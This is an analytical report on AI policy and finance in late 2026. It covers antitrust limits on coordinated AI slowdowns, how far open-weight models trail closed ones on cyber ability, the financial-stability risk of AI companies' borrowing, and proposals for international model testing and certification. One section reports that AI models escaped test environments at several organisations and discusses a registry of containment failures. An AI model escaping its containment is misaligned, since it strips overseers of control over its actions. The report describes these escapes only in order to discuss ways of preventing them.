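On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying US subscribers. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down, largely through the public statements of 12 September, and so reduced the value of the subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work.

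The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own and that the companies may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. They object to competitors deciding "among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes them.

The case looks weak based on the companies' public statements. Competitors who express the same opinion have not necessarily made an agreement, and American courts usually want evidence of one. Anthropic and OpenAI also had new models out by November, which makes it harder to show that subscribers lost anything. But even a weak lawsuit can make company lawyers nervous about a meeting on release dates. Lawfare argued that uncertainty about antitrust law already discourages developers from cooperating on safety, and that the problem is most acute for a coordinated pause.

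Amodei had already written that the government did not need to take part in talks between developers but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption.

Antitrust officials were sceptical too. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that combining regulation with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought genuine safety work needed no exemption because the law does not forbid it. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered a meeting to any developer with a concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration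 And Antitrust* collected these reactions.

Most of the experts who answered a question from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* likewise argues that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

Guidance would help most with sharing technical information. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC stated that companies could generally exchange details of cyber threats, such as the signs of a particular attack, without raising antitrust concerns. Two developers could probably rely on similar guidance to warn each other, and the banks, about a flaw their models found. But Mondaq points out that the 2014 statement does not settle whether competitors may agree on how fast to develop models or when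 to release them, which are the decisions that matter in the game. A company can reduce its legal risk by asking the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance.

Guidance also leaves private lawsuits possible. Subscribers brought the September case, and a favorable statement from the Justice Department would not have stopped them. An American waiver would not bind competition authorities in Europe either. A law that sets a minimum period between testing and release avoids most of these problems, because companies that obey the same law have not colluded. The voluntary White House accord gives them much less protection, so developers who want to slow down together have a practical reason to support regulation.

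### How long open-weight models leave

Even if every developer of closed models waited, criminals could eventually download something as good. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimated how far downloadable models trail closed ones in the ability to attack and defend software. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka found a smaller gap in general ability. His *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* calculated that on 3 December the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale, and the best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six.

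The two estimates are compatible, since a model can be good at writing and mathematics but poor at breaking into networks. The cyber figure matters more for banks, but the general figure is a reason to think the cyber gap could shrink, because the same improvements in reasoning and programming help with both.

The gap limits how much a delay can achieve. Suppose a closed model with new cyber abilities is ready on 1 January 2027, and its developer gives it to banks and software companies at once. If the gap is six and a half months, an open-weight model with similar abilities appears in mid-July. A rule delaying the closed model's public release until 1 April would protect everyone for three months. If the rule delayed release until the end of the year, the protection would still end in mid-July, and law-abiding customers would then go without the model while criminals used its equivalent.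 If the cyber gap fell to three months, even the shorter delay would only just be worthwhile.

These dates assume that makers of open-weight models progress independently of closed models. Some may learn from closed models, for example by training on their answers. Delaying the release of a closed model would then slow these makers too, so the delay would provide more time than these dates suggest.

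The same figures weaken Sacks's argument. A 30-day delay in the United States would still leave the best American models about two months ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro, while a six-month delay would put them behind it. Whether a rule in one country helps foreign competitors therefore depends heavily on how long it delays release.

In its *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November, the Bank of England said the abilities of open-weight models and AI agents had grown notably since July. According to 世界新聞網's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*, the Bank also repeated its July warning that open-weight models cost less to run and have safeguards that users can remove. Testing those safeguards before publication therefore gives little assurance about how a model will behave afterwards.

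Testers would have to assess how dangerous an open-weight model is with its safeguards removed. As long as American and Chinese rules allow developers to publish open-weight models untested, rules on closed models will protect banks only until open-weight models become as capable as closed ones.

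## November 2026: borrowing by AI companies as a financial risk

AI could also damage the financial system without anyone misusing a model. Technology companies are borrowing huge sums to build data centres, and some will struggle to repay if customers spend less on AI than investors expect.

At the FSB Plenary in Basel on 16 and 17 November, members pointed to a surge in debt for AI investment and warned of heavy repayment burdens and defaults if AI valuations or revenue fell short, according to 日本時事新聞's *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念* (2026). A year earlier, in Riyadh, they had worried mostly about the high prices of AI-related securities. Debt is usually the more serious problem for regulators. A fall in share prices makes shareholders poorer, but a default can leave a lender unable to pay its own creditors.

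Bailey had raised the subject in his August letter, alongside cyber risk. He was concerned about investors buying shares with borrowed money while prices are high and a few companies dominate the market. He also mentioned the "increasing cross-investment" between AI companies and hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres (quoted in Richter, 2026, *AI, Leverage out the Wazoo, Sky-High Asset Prices, Private Credit, Interconnectedness*).

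### What the companies owe

The Bank of England estimated in its November *Financial Stability Report* that hyperscalers would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. That is about 8 per cent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The industry as a whole, including chip makers and data-centre operators, is borrowing more than the British government. The borrowing will probably continue. In December 2025 the Bank of England cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half of the money coming from outside the hyperscalers, mostly as debt. This outside funding would average at least $500 billion a year.

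Bonds are easier to count than the companies' other obligations. The Bank put hyperscalers' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion. These commitments are promises to pay that a company does not record as debt, such as a lease on an unfinished data centre. The Federal Reserve's figures for seven large technology companies are similar. Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026) reported that in the second quarter their guarantees and contract commitments exceeded $2 trillion and their future leases approached $1 trillion, while their recorded debt was below $1 trillion.

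Some of these guarantees will never require a payment. Suppose a small cloud company borrows $700 million to help buy $1 billion worth of AI chips. The lender fears that newer chips will soon make these obsolete, so a hyperscaler guarantees that they will sell for at least $500 million in three years. If the small company fails and the chips sell for $200 million, the hyperscaler pays the other $300 million. If they sell for $500 million or more, it pays nothing. The Federal Reserve's total counts the maximum possible payment, so it overstates the likely loss. But chips lose value when demand for AI falls, and hyperscalers' own revenue falls at the same time, so many guarantees could come due when the companies behind them are least able to pay.

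Circular financing makes the industry's revenue harder to interpret. If a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, and the developer spends the money on the chip maker's products, the chip maker reports $10 billion in sales although no outside customer has paid for any AI. Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr said on 16 November that hyperscalers and chip makers had invested more than $100 billion in AI developers and cloud start-ups. *Top 10 Risks of the AI Boom to Financial Stability* (Richter, 2026) quotes his view that these sums are small for the investors but critical for the companies that receive them.

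A supplier can legitimately finance its customers, and the investment may pay off, but an AI developer funded this way eventually has to replace the supplier's money with revenue from paying customers. Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) reports that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has backed so many other companies that people speak of the "Bank of Nvidia". If its customers ran into trouble, Nvidia could lose sales, the value of its investments and money on its guarantees at the same time.

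### From disappointing revenue to government bonds

Several AI companies could report much lower revenue than investors expected even if AI itself does not fail. Customers might switch to cheaper models, a possibility that the ECB raised in its November review, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026). When a bank replaces a paid model with a free open-weight one, the developer loses revenue that it and its lenders were counting on.

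When share prices fall, an investor without debts can wait for them to recover, but one who has borrowed may have to sell. For example, a fund with $100 of its own money might borrow another $100 and buy $200 of shares. If the shares fall 10 per cent, it holds $180 of shares and still owes $100, so it has $80 of its own money left. Its exposure has risen from 2 times its own money to 2.25 times. To get back to 2 times, it has to cut its holding to $160 by selling $20 of shares and using the proceeds to repay debt.

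| Shares held per $100 of the fund's own money | Borrowed | Own money left after a 10% fall | Shares it must sell to restore its exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $0 | $90 | $0 |
| $200 | $100 | $80 | $20 |
| $300 | $200 | $70 | $60 |

The fund with triple exposure holds one and a half times as many shares as the fund with double exposure but has to sell three times as many. A modest increase in borrowing across the market can therefore cause a large increase in forced sales.

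Those sales may lower prices again. If they push prices down by another 2 per cent, the fund with double exposure has to sell a further $3.20 of shares, and the selling soon fades. If they push prices down by another 10 per cent, because many funds are selling and few investors want to buy, it has to sell a further $16. After a 10 per cent gain, by contrast, the fund would have to buy $20 of shares to keep its exposure at double, which helps explain how borrowing can also drive prices up.

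Some exchange-traded funds adjust their holdings like this every day because they promise investors a fixed multiple of the market's daily return. The Bank of England said in July that these funds had grown rapidly. It also said that hedge funds, which are lightly regulated funds for professional investors, had borrowed much more to buy shares. Hedge funds borrow through prime brokers, which are usually part of large banks. A fund with triple exposure loses all its own money if its shares fall by a third, and its broker bears any further loss. A cautious broker will demand more cash well before that point, which forces the fund to sell sooner.

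Credit also becomes more expensive. Barr said that financing costs had already risen significantly for weaker AI companies, which were turning to more complex loans secured on assets such as chips. Bloomberg reported that some private credit funds, which lend to companies in place of banks, have become more selective about data centres. A start-up that can't replace a maturing loan may cancel its order for chips, which would reduce the chip maker's revenue.

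Losses on AI shares could spread to government bonds because hedge funds own both. A fund that loses money on AI shares may sell government bonds to raise cash, since they are normally easy to sell. If many funds sell at once, bond prices fall and the government has to pay more to borrow. In November 2025, hedge funds had borrowed about £100 billion against British government bonds, known as gilts, according to City AM's *Bank of England sounds alarm on leveraged hedge fund bond bets*. That was the most since the Bank of England began keeping track in 2017.

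Governments also depend on AI indirectly. According to the Bank's July report, investors expect AI to speed up economic growth and so make public debt easier to bear. For a government whose debt equals one year's national income, growth one percentage point slower adds about one point a year to the ratio of debt to income. If AI adds less to growth than investors expect, public finances could therefore look worse even if no fund has to sell anything.

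An AI crash could lower governments' borrowing costs, because in most stock market crashes investors buy government bonds, which they consider safe. They may be less keen to do so while inflation is high and public debt is already a worry, so stress in bond markets is possible but far from certain.

Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve warned that lower share prices could also weaken consumer spending, according to Mint's *Fed’s Bowman Warns of Stock Correction If AI Bets Don’t Pan Out*. In July, the Bank of England examined a hypothetical fall in AI shares that lowered British GDP by up to 2.2 percentage points, according to LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns* (2026).

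### The autumn's falls in AI shares

AI share prices swung widely in the autumn. Companies in the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy American index, lost more than $4 trillion in market value in the week before the Bank's November report, though prices then partly recovered. The main share indices fell by around 4 to 6 per cent over three months, according to Milliken and Seers.

Some hedge funds reduced their borrowing, which made the falls larger, but the disruption did not spread widely. The Bank of England reported that gilt markets continued to work well and that the gap between buying and selling prices stayed within its usual range. France was a partial exception, because sales by hedge funds seem to have added to its government's borrowing costs, which fiscal and political uncertainty had already raised. This had only a limited effect on gilts.

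This is reassuring about small shocks but is weak evidence about large ones. After a 5 per cent fall, the fund with double exposure has to sell only $10 of shares, and if the fall takes three months, the fund has plenty of time to find buyers. The Bank itself thought that in a more severe shock, losses on shares could lead international investors to sell government bonds.

### Why the boom may be sound

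Much of the money comes from hyperscalers, which have large profits from other businesses and strong credit ratings, and pay for a good part of their data centres out of current income. The rise in AI shares up to July also partly reflected higher earnings. According to the Bank, AI investment has supported global growth during an energy shock. Barr was "less concerned about direct losses" because debt still played a limited part in the boom, and he accepted that demand for AI might exceed the new capacity, according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’*.

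This argument is convincing for the hyperscalers' own bonds but weaker for start-ups that buy chips on credit and for developers such as OpenAI, which in the spring was losing more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue. The hyperscalers' guarantees also expose the strong companies to losses if the weak ones fail to pay.

Investors can lose money on a technology even if it proves useful. In the late 1990s, telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable, and some of it lay unused for years after the crash. Barr compared hyperscalers' investment and debt since 2020 with that boom and said they had not yet overtaken it but "may do so soon". The unused cable could still carry traffic once demand caught up, but AI chips, which make up most of a data centre's cost, may be obsolete before demand for them catches up.

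In July the Bank saw little evidence that AI companies were making it harder for other businesses or governments to borrow, but by November it thought their demand for money might be contributing to higher interest rates worldwide. The Bank for International Settlements had warned in June of overinvestment like that in earlier technology booms, according to Financial Express' *'Act now'*.

### What regulators can do about it

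Financial regulators have managed lending booms for decades, and the FSB was created after one led to the 2008 financial crisis. They employ people who can value loans, and they can measure the risk in money. Nobody has an equally good measure of how dangerous an AI model is. Regulators also have more control over AI companies' borrowing than over criminals' use of AI models, because the companies need lenders and supervisors can make some lenders more careful.

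A stress test estimates whether a bank would survive a specified set of losses. The Bank of England is also running an exercise on private credit and other private markets to see how banks, funds and insurers would react to the same shock. This can reveal problems that separate tests miss, such as ten funds all planning to raise cash by selling similar loans to the same few buyers. An exercise of this kind would be a good way to examine AI debt, because the largest American banks alone have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data centres, related financing vehicles and utilities.

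Better disclosure would show who has guaranteed what. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee wants market participants to understand the size, concentration and interconnections of their exposures, but lenders can do that only if borrowers disclose their commitments in a comparable form. Barr pointed out that companies usually report off-balance-sheet obligations at face value but discount recorded ones because payment is years away, which makes the two hard to compare. Securities regulators, some of which belong to the FSB, can change these rules for listed companies.

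On the day it warned about AI borrowing, the Bank of England also proposed to lower British lenders' capital requirements by another 0.3 percentage points, which it expected to free up about £100 billion for lending. Capital is shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses before its depositors and other creditors lose anything. The proposal can be defended despite its seemingly odd timing, because it mainly helps lenders that focus on Britain, while much of the risk from AI lies with hedge funds, private credit and large international banks. Katharine Braddick, the deputy governor responsible for bank supervision, said that preparing for a change in investors' mood on AI was "a very live part of our supervision", according to Milliken and Seers.

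Limits on borrowing would deal most directly with forced sales. One method is a minimum haircut, the gap between the value of a bond and what a fund may borrow against it. With a haircut of 2 per cent, a fund can borrow £98 against £100 of gilts, so its holdings can be at most 50 times its own money. Raising the haircut to 4 per cent lowers the maximum to 25 times. In July 2025 the FSB agreed recommendations on borrowing by funds and other non-banks. Bailey said in December 2025 that the Bank was exploring ways to limit hedge funds' bets on gilts. In November 2026 the FSB's Plenary discussed a public consultation on how to measure the danger in government bond markets.

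These tools have gaps too. Many of the hedge funds that trade gilts are foreign, so a British limit could lead them to borrow from brokers elsewhere. Supervisors can tell a bank to lend less to data centres, but the data centres may then borrow from private credit funds, where the ECB considers safeguards less developed. Regulators also have little control over how much AI companies borrow.

Release rules could make the debt problem slightly worse, because a developer that has to wait to release a model earns its revenue later while its loan payments stay the same. A 30-day delay should matter little for debts that run for years, as long as lenders know about it in advance. An unexpected ban lasting many months could disappoint investors enough to start a sell-off. Central bankers who want both safer releases and stable markets therefore have a reason to prefer short waiting periods with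 fixed dates.

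## November and December 2026: proposals for joint testing and their prospects

On 26 November, the day the Bank of England published its *Financial Stability Report*, Bailey called for more international cooperation in testing new AI models before and after release. He especially wanted China to take part. "AI does not stop at the borders," he said, according to Milliken and Seers.

His August letter had asked governments only for "appropriate steps", but in July he had already written to the Daily Mail that the Bank wanted stronger coordination on testing frontier models before wider deployment, according to Investment International's *Bank of England governor rebuffs cybersecurity aspersions but calls for international alignment*. That month he also told The Guardian that the United States could not strengthen its defences alone because the system is so interconnected (Formosa Deportiva's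 *Cooperación global necesaria para abordar las amenazas de la IA* carried the interview in Spanish). By the end of September he thought governments had to understand and control powerful AI before regulating it, as Harding (2026) reported in *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor*.

Starting with tests makes sense for a central banker, because a test needs no new law if the developer agrees to it, and the Bank already relies on AISI's results. But a bad result won't delay a release unless someone has the power to act on it. In his call, Bailey did not say who would run the tests, who would pay for them or what would happen if a model failed. Several other people have proposed answers.

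### A registry of escapes

On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for an international body to oversee how developers contain models that can attack software. The body would set industry-wide standards and keep a registry of serious incidents, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. Frontier models would at first run on computers with no connection to outside networks. Developers would have to report every containment failure, and the public would eventually see the reports, according to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026).

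A registry might have helped in the summer of 2026, when models escaped from test environments at several organisations. If the first developer had told the others how its agents escaped, they could have checked their own sandboxes for the same flaw.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign and blames the incidents mainly on poor engineering. The signatories partly agree. They called some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. LeCun's diagnosis is a reason to doubt predictions that AI will escape human control, but it is also a good argument for containment standards, which are best at preventing poor engineering.

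The body would do less about release. Even if a developer contained a model perfectly during tests, criminals could still buy it once it went on sale. This limit may make the proposal easier for governments to accept, because they would not be letting foreigners decide which products to delay.

BetaKit reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, suggested a more ambitious idea, a "technology stability board" that would regulate testing, evaluation and release and also collect incident reports. Its name resembles the FSB's, but it would need powers that the FSB has never had.

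### A self-regulator or a certificate

In the summer Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, proposed an AI version of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk praised the idea. Hassabis stopped running Google's AI work in August and plans to spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). He has also called for international standards.

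FINRA is a private organisation, but American law requires most brokers that deal with the public to join it. It writes rules, sends examiners into firms, and can fine or expel members. Expulsion usually puts a firm out of business. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA. FINRA gets most of its money from members' fees, so it does not depend on Congress for a budget and can pay its staff more than the government could. Higher pay would matter for AI, because people who can test a frontier model can earn a great deal by working for its developer.

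The comparison with FINRA is weaker on independence. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can upset any one of them without endangering its budget. Only six companies signed the White House accord in September, and if they shared the cost of a regulator equally, each would supply a sixth of its budget. The threat of expulsion would also not deter developers unless the law made membership compulsory, since a developer that disliked a test result could resign.

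Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create a new expert agency instead. They argue that rules for a few frontier developers would not address related problems such as concentration in the cloud market and the collection of personal data. Banks have reason to sympathise, because they depend on the cloud companies at least as much as on the developers. But Congress would probably need longer to agree on an agency with such a wide remit, and the banks' most urgent problem is the next few models.

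Hank Paulson, US Treasury Secretary during the 2008 crisis, has made the American proposal closest to Bailey's request. In *النظام المالي الأمريكي لا يواكب الذكاء الاصطناعي*, he asks regulators and developers to design a certification process that would decide whether, when and how companies may release new models. He would give central roles to the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, other financial regulators and the security agencies. Developers would have to report break-ins and dangerous behaviour at the first sign. Certification could stop a release, which a joint test cannot. Paulson concedes that it will not be easy, because regulators are still acquiring the technical skills.

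### Britain's year in charge of the G20

Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States after the Miami summit in December. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that he wanted the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Its leaders are due to meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

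In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the government set out four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is for good purposes, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

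AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the Miami summit, and Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries. The offer is probably the most useful part of the plan for Bailey, because few governments can test a frontier model themselves, and a country that has worked with AISI's testers is more likely to trust their results.

Burnham was worried mainly about AI that builds better AI with little human help. AISI had written to him that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. It also said it was highly uncertain about what would happen. Burnham also mentioned cyber attacks, including one in November that disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions. The National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks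 that month than in the previous six months combined. Some of that increase may have come from organisations looking harder for signs of AI, and Burnham gave no breakdown.

A compact on human control could easily leave out the early warning and repair time that banks need most. The FSB's agenda for 2027 will not fill this gap, because its work on AI still concerns safe adoption by financial firms, not the testing of developers' models. The G20 could, for example, ask the FSB to estimate how many days banks in each country need to install an urgent update. The negotiators in Manchester could then base a waiting period on that estimate.

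Britain wants an international agreement before it passes its own AI law, although Parliament is pressing for stronger oversight at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting avoids a law that American developers could escape by staying out of the British market. It also means Burnham is asking other countries to impose duties that Britain has not. He could easily reduce that problem with a law on reporting serious AI incidents. His AI minister said in October that the government would consider one.

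He may not persuade every G20 member to join the compact. One person familiar with the government's discussions spoke of building something close to a "coalition of the willing", according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of Politico's reporting. Few people know what form the compact will take. Britain will probably avoid any major move in Miami and begin with private talks.

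Part of such a coalition already exists. In the autumn, 20 countries and the EU issued a joint statement calling for measures to control frontier models. Norway and Finland led it, and Australia, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), but Britain did not sign.

Developers have been more receptive to principles than to rules. On 4 December executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon went to Buckingham Palace, where King Charles presented principles that the industry had helped to write. Under one principle, developers and those who deploy AI share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". The National notes that the principles are not meant to shape future regulation. A bank that lost money in an attack would also find it hard to base a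 claim on a term as vague as "proportionate".

### Access to the market as a penalty

Robert Trager of Oxford University has proposed the plan with the clearest means of enforcement. In an essay for Foreign Affairs, also published in Greek as *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026), he models it on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets anti-money-laundering standards.

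The FATF assesses whether a country's laws and regulators stop money laundering, but does not inspect banks. It puts countries that fall short on a grey list or, in the worst cases, a blacklist. Members must scrutinise transactions with blacklisted countries more closely. A bank that handles a risky customer badly can face an enormous fine or lose the ability to clear payments in dollars. Many banks therefore stop doing business in blacklisted countries, which harms the countries far more than anything the FATF could do itself.

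Trager's AI body would work similarly. Members would agree on standards, such as requiring developers to accept outside evaluation and report incidents, and each would write them into national law. The body would check those laws and certify the countries that passed. Members could then refuse to buy AI services from countries without certification, or to sell them advanced chips, cloud computing and chipmaking machines. The G7 created the FATF in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration, without a treaty, and a paragraph in the Manchester communiqué could be enough to start the AI body. Trager thinks countries could set it up within months.

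| Proposal | Who takes part | What it does | What happens to those who refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bailey's joint testing | Governments, including China's | Tests models before and after release | Nothing so far |
| The scientists' body | Developers and testers everywhere | Sets containment standards and keeps an incident registry | Depends on national law |
| Hassabis's self-regulator | Developers | Writes rules and examines companies, if it follows FINRA | Fines or expulsion, if the law makes membership compulsory |
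| Paulson's certification | American regulators and developers | Decides whether and when a model may be released | No certificate, so no release |
| Burnham's Manchester Compact | The G20 or a smaller group | Agrees on four guardrails | Not settled |
| Trager's standards body | Countries | Certifies that national rules meet its standards | Loss of trade in AI, chips and equipment |

Money should be one of the smaller obstacles. The American government's testing centre receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). AISI's budget is therefore about $80 million a year. If 20 countries split the cost of an institute that size, each would pay about $4 million a year, less than half of what the United States spends on its own centre. In return, though, contributing governments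 will want access to models that belong to a few American and Chinese companies.

### The United States and China

Britain can lead efforts to agree global guardrails but needs both of those countries on board, according to Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026). Rules on release certainly require both, but a smaller group could start work on incident reporting or recovery plans without them.

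Neither country looks close to an agreement. Trager describes their attempts to cooperate on AI safety as weak and overshadowed by mistrust, and he sees little hope at present of a binding treaty on the pace of development. In September President Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. China has been willing to discuss evidence. Like more than 30 other countries and organisations, it nominated a member of the panel that advised on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but the panel gave only technical feedback and endorsed no policy.

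A pact between the United States and China may not require trust. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues for shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Each side would hold back only if it were confident enough that the other was held back too. The two developers in the release game have the same problem, and the solution there was to let each see what the other was doing.

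Tests after release could provide some of that visibility. Suppose Chinese testers report that a new Chinese model broke into a standard simulated network in 20 of 100 attempts, below an agreed limit. The developer then publishes the model's parameters, and AISI downloads them, runs the same test and gets 45 successes in 100. If the model's true success rate were the same in both tests, a gap that large would occur less than once in 1,000 times. The Chinese testers may not have lied, since AISI could have given the model better tools or removed its safeguards. But they would have to explain the difference, and the possibility of another such check would make it riskier to report a false score next time.

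The check works less well in the other direction, because American developers keep their best models closed and do not generally sell them in China. Chinese testers would need special access. The United States withheld such access even from Britain for a few weeks in the autumn, so Washington seems unlikely to grant it to Beijing soon. Exchanging test methods would be more realistic at first, with each country running the tests on its own models.

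The United States might also move first. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American progress. By those figures, learning from American progress saves them about seven months. If American developers held their models back for an extra six months of safety tests, Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to learn from them, and the real gap might hardly change.

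This is a good answer to the claim that an American rule would hand the lead to China, but it depends on how Chinese developers learn. Delaying a release stops them from training on the new model's answers. ChinaTalk also lists stolen secrets, published research and ideas that leak out of San Francisco through conversation as ways they learn, and a delay does nothing about those. The American companies would also lose revenue while they waited, even if their Chinese competitors did not gain it.

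### How countries have treated earlier financial standards

Financial regulators have spent decades trying to get countries to apply the same rules. They had the most success soon after the 2008 crisis, when every member of the Basel Committee brought in the first parts of Basel III, a package of rules for banks. These parts required banks to meet higher capital requirements and hold enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. Taxpayers had just rescued banks, so politicians could not easily take the banks' side. It also helped that supervisors already had power over the banks, and that the rules produced ratios that supervisors, investors and other banks could compare across countries.

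The last part of Basel III has gone much worse. The Committee agreed it in December 2017, to start in January 2022, and then allowed another year because of the pandemic. The EU applied most of it in January 2025. Britain chose January 2027, nine years after the agreement. American regulators published a proposal in 2023 that would have raised large banks' capital requirements by about 16 per cent, but the banks objected and the regulators dropped it and started again. The EU and Britain then postponed some of their own rules, partly so that their banks would not be at a disadvantage. AI developers might similarly wait for a competitor to stop before stopping themselves.

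The FSB's interim review of implementation, sent to the G20 in October 2025, found progress since 2008, but members had left some reforms unfinished and applied others inconsistently. A peer review of crypto rules the same month found significant gaps. Fewer than half of the jurisdictions had completed their rules for crypto-assets, and only a handful had done so for stablecoins that could be used worldwide. Crypto companies can move to wherever the rules are loosest, and so could an AI developer that publishes open-weight models.

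The FSB can't set standards by consensus without the agreement of the United States, its largest member, though it can continue to meet. For example, it paused new policy on climate risks after the United States withdrew from its climate work in 2025.

The FATF has done better, growing from 16 to 40 members, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply its standards. Its own 2022 report on compliance found that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws and rules, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but that many were not using them effectively. Trager's AI body could have the same problem, because it could confirm from a country's statutes that developers must report incidents, but not that anyone checks whether they do.

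The FATF's penalties also work best against countries that need the dollar more than the world needs them. In 2025 its blacklist consisted of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. An AI body would have to be willing to list the United States or China. Its members do have some leverage, since the Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips and South Korea makes memory. Trager thinks both powers would probably join, especially if their trading partners did. That may be optimistic, because the US government knows that a country that cut off American AI services would also cut off its own banks' defences.

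The G20 adopted non-binding AI principles in 2019. Turobov (2025), in *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, reports an analysis of 71 G20 documents from 2016 to 2024, none of which described AI as a race or rivalry between countries. He takes this as evidence that cooperation can last. The documents show that the G20's members can agree on a tone, but they kept that tone while the race between American and Chinese companies was speeding up. Similarly, Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) called the United Nations' new scientific panel and annual dialogue on AI a symbolic triumph but expected them to be mostly powerless.

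The other worry is that a standard may come too late. The Manchester summit is nearly a year away. Epoch AI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier implies that criminals will be able to download a model as good at hacking as today's frontier models by the summer of 2027. A standard that took as long as the final Basel III reforms would arrive in the mid-2030s.

Governments have sometimes acted much faster after a crisis. The FATF adopted new rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that an AI crisis could lead to serious coordination if governments have prepared for it. It recommends that they agree in advance on which risks are unacceptable and draft treaties in separate parts that countries could adopt quickly. A crisis is a bad way to get a release standard,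 but drafting takes little effort. If Burnham's compact turns out vague, a finished text on early access and incident reports would still be useful in the week after a failure at a large bank.

### The cryptography findings

In early December, a new case tested how governments share what AI discovers. Anthropic and OpenAI had used their models to find weaknesses in cryptography, and they told the US government first. The New York Times then reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

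The companies announced no pause in their joint statement of 5 December. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. Regulators in Britain and Switzerland have warned banks.

Banks use cryptography to keep messages secret and to prove who sent them. When one bank tells another to pay out £5 million, a digital signature shows the instruction is genuine. If a criminal could forge the signature, the receiving bank could not tell a real payment from a theft. Banks everywhere rely on the same few methods, so a serious flaw in one would be worse than the failure of almost any supplier, because there would be no unaffected competitor to switch to.

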